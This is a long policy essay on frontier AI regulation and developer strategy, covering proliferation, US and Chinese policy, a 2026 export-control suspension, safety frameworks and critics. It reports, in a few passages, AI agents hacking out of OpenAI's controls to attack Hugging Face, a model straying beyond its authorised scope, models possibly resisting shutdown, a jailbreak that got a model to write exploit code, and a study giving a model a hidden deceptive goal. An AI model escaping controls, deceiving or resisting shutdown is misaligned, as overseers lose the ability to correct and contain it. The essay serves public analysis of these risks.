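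The developer often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the difference depends on facts it can't see. Someone who asks a model to alter a photograph of a friend may have the friend's consent, or may be planning to harass them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore accept that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses also hinder good ones. For example, suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred for each harmful request it stops.

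The proliferation problem is that models spread. The best models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but running a finished model is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. A model can spread when its developer publishes it, somebody steals it (possibly before release), or another group reproduces it. Other groups usually took one to two years to match newly announced results.

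In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week people had posted the parameters on public websites, against Meta's terms. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, and two years later researchers published OpenFold, which was similarly capable and easier to run. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better language model. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on Alpaca, an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model.

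These cases are not equally worrying. Only the LLaMA leak gave the public an exact copy of a model that its developer had tried to restrict. OpenFold benefited science. DeepMind was already one of the richest AI laboratories in the world, so its success is weak evidence of what a criminal group could do. Alpaca was cheap, but later research found that models made this way did not match the larger model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their examples might not be typical and that some were harmless or beneficial. Still, the examples support the narrower point that a developer can't count on keeping an ability to itself for more than a year or two.

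The problems are worse in combination. A developer might publish a model, learn a year later that it can help with a weapon, and have no way to recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should begin during development and continue after release. They wanted safety standards, a duty for developers to tell regulators about the most advanced projects, and a way to enforce both, possibly by requiring a licence to release or even develop a model.

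Requiring a licence to develop software would be a large step, and the proposal itself warned about over-regulation. Its main protection against this was to apply the rules only to a few expensive projects, with lighter rules for other AI. Later laws have also required less than a licence. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not require developers to get permission first.

Critics also object that large companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since some contributors to the 2023 paper worked for such companies. A high compute threshold addresses this concern for universities and small firms by exempting them. It does less to protect a challenger that has just become large enough to be covered, because that company faces compliance costs similar to those of the large companies with much less revenue.

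Another worry is that developers will move to places with weaker rules. Moving does not help a company much when a law applies to anyone who sells in the market, as the EU's AI Act does. But the company can keep its product out of that market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new Llama model that handled images as well as text, because it found European regulation unpredictable. That incident mainly concerned data protection, but Europeans would also lose the benefits of a model if a company withheld it because of a safety law.

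### Acting while experts disagree

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked three academic leaders what California should do instead. Their working group recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group expected large benefits in medicine, farming, education and other fields, but also thought that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. It noted that experts disagree on how likely this is, and it didn't endorse any particular bill.

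The group's main argument was that a government that waits for harm before it acts will have no evidence of a catastrophe until one happens. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted officials to consider simulations, attempts to break a model's safeguards and the history of other industries as well as recorded harms. They also wanted laws that would produce better evidence, including protection for whistleblowers, independent testing and a system for reporting incidents. These measures are useful even if the worst risks turn out to be small, because governments would need them to find that out.

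Independent checks are also the best answer to the worry about industry influence, because a regulator that relies on a company's own account can do little to resist that influence. But independence is hard to arrange in such a small field. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three people Newsom asked, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its head of global affairs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, describes the same difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Overall, the report concludes that abilities are improving quickly but unevenly, evidence about the risks is arriving more slowly, and safeguards are getting better but still fail. It recommends several layers of safeguards because no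 single one is reliable. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Bengio said that the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to support this one.

### Leadership as security

By July 2025, the US government had a different argument. That month the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with the heading "Winning the Race". According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military advantages. It concluded that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and recommended fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and exports of American AI to allies.

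Proliferation strengthens this argument. If rivals can reproduce an advance within a year or two, a country that holds back delays it only briefly and may lose its lead. A country that goes first can use the advance to find and fix weaknesses in its own software before an enemy has the same ability. It can also shape the standards that others follow, and American officials would prefer that China not set them.

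The plan also addressed dangerous capabilities. It asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for cyber, biological and other national security risks. It called for screening the customers of companies that make synthetic DNA, research on controlling AI systems, and help in protecting developers against theft, since a lead in AI is of little use if a rival can steal the model.

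The argument is weakest on loss of control. Being ahead of China helps against a Chinese cyberattack but not against an American model that its developer can't control, and the leading country would probably face that danger first. The plan also encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, so that other countries would build on American technology. That may well spread American influence, but it makes the models available to everyone the plan was meant to guard against.

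Supporters of the argument also disagree about what protects the lead. In December 2025, according to Lau and colleagues, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Many in Congress who want to beat China would rather ban sales of the most advanced chips.

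Vice President JD Vance had already raised the objection about industry capture in a February 2025 speech in Paris. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That is a fair question, and it applies equally when a company asks not to be regulated.

Trump has repeatedly resisted measures that might slow the industry. On 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). He signed a revised order on 2 June. It invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models before release, for up to 30 days instead of the 90 in the first draft, according to Taft's *President Trump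 Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Although the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence for developing or distributing a model, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement ten days after Trump signed it.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

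On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

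In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is a risk of diversion to military intelligence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the use of the second ground odd, since that rule concerns a defined set of military intelligence users. The order, by contrast, applied to foreigners of every nationality.

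The immediate cause was apparently a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld little that China did not already have.

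Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The government's case was also stronger than the Amazon report alone suggests. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, so a cautious official could reasonably treat a small bypass as a warning of a larger one. An unnamed senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed the company's response to the problem and a loss of trust.

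Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The company still said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Members of Congress had similar doubts. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June, they asked what facts supported the order and whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

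On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

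Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anderljung and colleagues had described this trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing good use three years earlier. In June there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. To help governments and companies judge this, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools.

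The suspension also weakened American leadership, which the administration most wanted to protect. It cut off organisations using the models for defence and created uncertainty among allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own AI. An ally that fears losing access overnight has a good reason to build its own models or buy elsewhere, so emergency powers can drive customers away, much as strict regulation might do to developers.

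The administration returned to voluntary measures in September, when Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP reports that the accord did not rule out future regulation, but that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord does poorly by Vance's own test, because the companies can benefit from the appearance of oversight without any legal duty to accept it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP that oversight gets harder as the models become more powerful.

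### China's position

Chinese officials combine parts of both arguments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That is close to the British view that safety makes the benefits possible. China's national safety framework, revised in September 2025, includes the risk that AI could escape human control.

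China also presents access to AI as a matter of fairness between countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 gives development and security equal weight, supports a role for the United Nations, and opposes technological barriers and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government published an action plan that promotes open-source AI and help for developing countries.

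China has an obvious national interest in a principle against technological barriers, because US controls limit the chips its companies can buy. Still, its concern about safety is more than diplomacy. China already requires providers of public chatbots to register with the authorities and undergo security assessments. Those rules deal largely with content and social stability, and are not a law on catastrophic risk like California's.

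The central premise of the American argument is that China won't slow down if the United States does. Official statements from Beijing don't show otherwise, but they do show that China's leaders recognise some of the same dangers, which would make an agreement on them possible in principle. Both governments encourage open-weight models, so neither policy does much to limit proliferation.

### Congress after the November elections

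Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House from January, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an exit poll reported in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure includes voters angry about electricity bills and local construction, so it isn't a clear mandate on catastrophic risk. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

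The bills range from reporting duties to outright bans. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to restrict or suspend a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No statute explicitly gave the government this kind of power in June. A minor jailbreak would probably not meet the bill's standard. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a process for testing models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill that would allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents.

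The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to block models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards are in place.

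Lawmakers agree on the general aim but not on a bill. According to Politico (Lau et al.), Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted her changes, and she may go ahead without him. They disagree partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, a question Congress has not settled either. Developers say that many different state laws would be costly to follow. But if Congress overrides those laws with a weaker one, the public loses protections that are already in force.

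The parties cooperate to some extent. Two Democrats and a Republican now lead a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, whose more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. The framework covers children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and training people to use AI, but not catastrophic risk.

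Democrats can't pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that is 31 more votes than the Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate.

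## The developers' case

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building stronger models ever since. All three men make much the same argument for doing so, that powerful AI would bring very large benefits and that somebody will build it whatever one company decides. They argue that it is better for careful developers to be at the front, where they can study the dangers and influence how the others behave.

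### Why build it at all

Amodei (2024) gave the fullest account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, curing most diseases and speeding up growth in poor countries. By "powerful AI" he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He wrote that he concentrates on the risks largely because he sees them as the only obstacle to this future. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so.

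If the developers are right, refusing to build frontier AI would lead to deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The claim that someone will build AI anyway predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The two helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei made the same argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the recipe is so simple that if one company stops, others will get there almost as soon, and that if all the democracies stop, authoritarian governments will carry on.

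Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. By that estimate, the world would gain only a few months if the leader dropped out. This assumes that the others would develop AI just as fast with nobody ahead of them, which critics doubt.

Being at the front is supposed to help in two ways, the first of which is research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic considered advanced models essential for safety work. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether standard training would remove the deception. A model too weak to deceive anyone would be little use for this. Amodei now says that studying the alignment risks of 2023's models was like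 experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. His comparison supports the case for working with strong models, but it also suggests that Anthropic's first years near the frontier taught it less about those risks than its founders had hoped.

The second is influence over other companies, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

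Safety practices do spread among developers. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Altman made the same promise that day. It is hard to know how much of this comes from Anthropic's example, since governments were also pressing companies for safety frameworks at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

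The argument also depends on care being enough to make the technology safe. In January, Amodei rejected the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argued that this view assumes a model that single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text. He accepted a weaker worry, that models behave in strange ways nobody predicted and that some of this behaviour could be persistent and destructive. By November he was confident that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

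Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. The complaint is fair about the opening of the November essay but less fair about the January essay. But the January arguments show only that disaster isn't inevitable, not that a careful company can make it very unlikely.

### Meta's different view

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agrees about the benefits but doesn't want a few careful companies to hold the strongest models. In a 2024 open letter, he argued that publishing models prevents that concentration of power and lets large, well-resourced institutions check smaller bad actors. He also thought that keeping models closed would do little to keep them from China, whose spies could steal them anyway. By July 2025, however, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

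Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not joined the others' calls to slow down. In August 2026, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to such models. In September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Satya Nadella of Microsoft takes a position between Zuckerberg's and the others'. He backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control AI, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

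Spreading models widely is a reasonable protection against one company or government becoming too powerful. It works less well against a model that nobody controls, because each new copy is another one that could get out of control.

### How safety frameworks work

A developer that wants to be careful needs a way to decide when to hold back. Safety frameworks use if-then rules for this. If tests show that a model has reached a given level of dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before continuing.

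The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds are far higher than the 50 people or $1 billion in California's law. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones.

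In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today. It might carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automatically find and exploit flaws useful in real operations. It is Critical if it can do much more without human help, such as finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks for them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

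OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a High model, and it must protect the model's parameters from theft. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In the 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

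OpenAI can still release a model that it classes at the higher level. It classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later, reserving the model's full cyber abilities for a small group. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. More dangerous models needed stricter security and controls on use. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has Critical Capability Levels, with warning thresholds set below them so that testers notice before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing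 it. Google DeepMind also has a level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked areas in 2025.

All three companies' rules make allowances for competition. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little if only one company adopts them. Anthropic added its own exception in February 2026. The rules are therefore weakest in a close race, when a careful developer most needs to behave differently from the others.

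### What the companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors pushed ahead.

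A company's policy of holding back only when it is well ahead follows from the claim that someone will build frontier AI anyway. But the policy undermines the claim about setting an example, because companies that are behind cannot do the same.

In July, 1,171 employees of several frontier companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask for a pause, which may be why Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could both sign the letter.

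Both companies then voluntarily paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks.

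In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

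The pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks and still compete, which makes the February reasoning look too pessimistic. But the summer pauses followed failures, so they aren't evidence that the frameworks catch problems beforehand.

Amodei also changed his position. In January he had written that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, though he thought limits on China's access to chips might allow some moderation. On 12 September he called for a slowdown, citing the growing use of AI to build AI and the break-in at Hugging Face. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

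*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk agreed, and that Hassabis called it the "right path forward". In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry-wide standards body to test frontier models before release. The governments that would have to help were less keen. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

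Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October. It warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported, and that models might resist being shut down. Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The disclosures are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, since a company can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus.

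Developers are also under financial pressure. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which it expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. Revenue has grown quickly since then, but bills this size make it expensive to delay a new product.

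Anthropic accepted some of that expense on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports that it is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January.

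He called six weeks "very substantial". He thinks the best US models lead China's by six to twelve months, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Google, which did not join in, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a news aggregator.

### Two proposals for shared limits

Amodei published an outline for a federal law alongside the November announcement. It has five principles: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Companies would have to assess a model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release.

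The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. A 90-day wait would allow at most four successive generations a year, and a 60-day wait at most six, however fast AI researchers became. Anthropic now applies a 14-day wait to itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year, and exempts safety work. Existing models could continue doing research during the wait, so the rule limits how fast improvements build on one another more than it limits the total amount of research.

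Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

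To measure the thresholds they suggest perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity is a way of expressing how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. At one in four, the perplexity is 4, so lower is better. The measure is precise, but it largely misses what models gain from reasoning step by step. Pachocki has acknowledged this limitation and that scores from different companies are hard to compare, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

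Diario TI points out that the main difference is who sets the limits. Amodei wants the law to set them, while OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies and doesn't say who would check compliance. Companies relaxed their own rules under competition over the past year, so Amodei's approach looks more likely to hold when they compete closely, though Congress would have to be willing to pass it.

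### Does the argument create the race?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself. The history gives him some support, because the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all thought the field needed a better competitor, and each new company added to the competition. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly so that Google would not be alone at the front. Amodei and other OpenAI employees left in 2021 to start Anthropic, which they wanted to be more careful. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023.

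Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission. He also says that the Race to the Top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that, if so, Anthropic could have much of the influence without pushing the frontier forward.

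Nobody can know how the past decade would have gone without Anthropic, so neither side can prove its case. But the claim that someone will build frontier AI anyway is much weaker if rivals speed up in response to the leader. In that case, a leader that slowed down could give the world more time than its few months' lead over the next company.

### Is the talk of danger marketing?

Some people in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates AI's risks to boost Anthropic's reputation and business, and critics have called the company's approach "safety theater". He told CBS News in 2025 (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*) that his concerns are genuine, and that people can check some of his claims now and others only later.

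Warning about danger is easy, and it can help sell a product by making it sound powerful. Postponing a product is harder to explain as advertising. The pauses and the November delay are therefore better evidence of the developers' sincerity than any essay or prospectus, even if a few weeks is a small sacrifice.

A company can sincerely believe in a danger and still gain from the rules it proposes. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar charge after the November essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that incumbents would write rules suited to companies that can afford large legal teams, which would keep others out, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the kill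 switch.

Amodei replies that rules should be as light as possible and spare small companies, as the revenue tests in California and New York are meant to do. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether these exemptions free them from extra compliance burdens. His other positions are harder to reconcile with regulatory capture. A company looking for easy treatment would want one weak federal law that overrode state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and says that following the law should not shield AI companies from liability.

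Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger. The June suspension showed how suddenly a government can use such a power, and Amodei's plan would give regulators more of it. The legal process Anthropic asked for at the time would limit the danger but not remove it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects that Anthropic should not set the pace, because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader most. Amodei has said much the same about the industry as a whole, telling CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

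## Two dissents: the danger is overstated, or too great to accept

Most governments and developers assume that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but that people can still get its benefits if they are careful. Some critics think a catastrophe is unlikely, or that those who warn of one are wrong about what the danger is. Others think that nobody knows how to build much more capable systems safely, so no benefit could justify building them now.

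### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known case against alarm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy, but over decades and with people in charge. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

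They expect slow change because a better model has little effect until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners first had to redesign their factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. Early AI use was also light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

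Caution slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what the doctor already knew.

That evidence predates today's agents, but Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), argues that agents have a similar problem. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a business could safely give it. Or it might fail at random three times in ten on any task, and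 then its chance of completing five in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. He evidently doesn't think one has arrived. In the keynote he said that an agent can for now be only two of three things: general-purpose, automated and fit for high-stakes work.

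### Power, control and resilience

On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how much it can change in the world. A model that could run an electricity grid has no power over the grid until somebody connects the two. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that "superintelligence" is a slippery concept that has clouded people's reasoning about this.

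They would therefore limit AI's power from outside, through restricted permissions, monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs and human approval for important steps. These limits don't require alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people want. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

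Events in July 2026 counted against that claim. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that AI agents OpenAI was evaluating had hacked their way out of the company's controls. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) concluded that even frontier companies can't guarantee alignment in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since their approach doesn't depend on alignment, but the outside controls also failed, at one of the companies best placed to build them.

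The incident may also support their view. The Advisor Perspectives column *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) points out that OpenAI had switched off the normal safeguards for the test, supplied the tools and given the agents a test to pass. The column blames human failures throughout. The agents also did not copy themselves to other computers. Their parameters kept running on OpenAI's own machines, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). Better security might well have stopped the attack, although that is less comforting if leading companies don't apply it.

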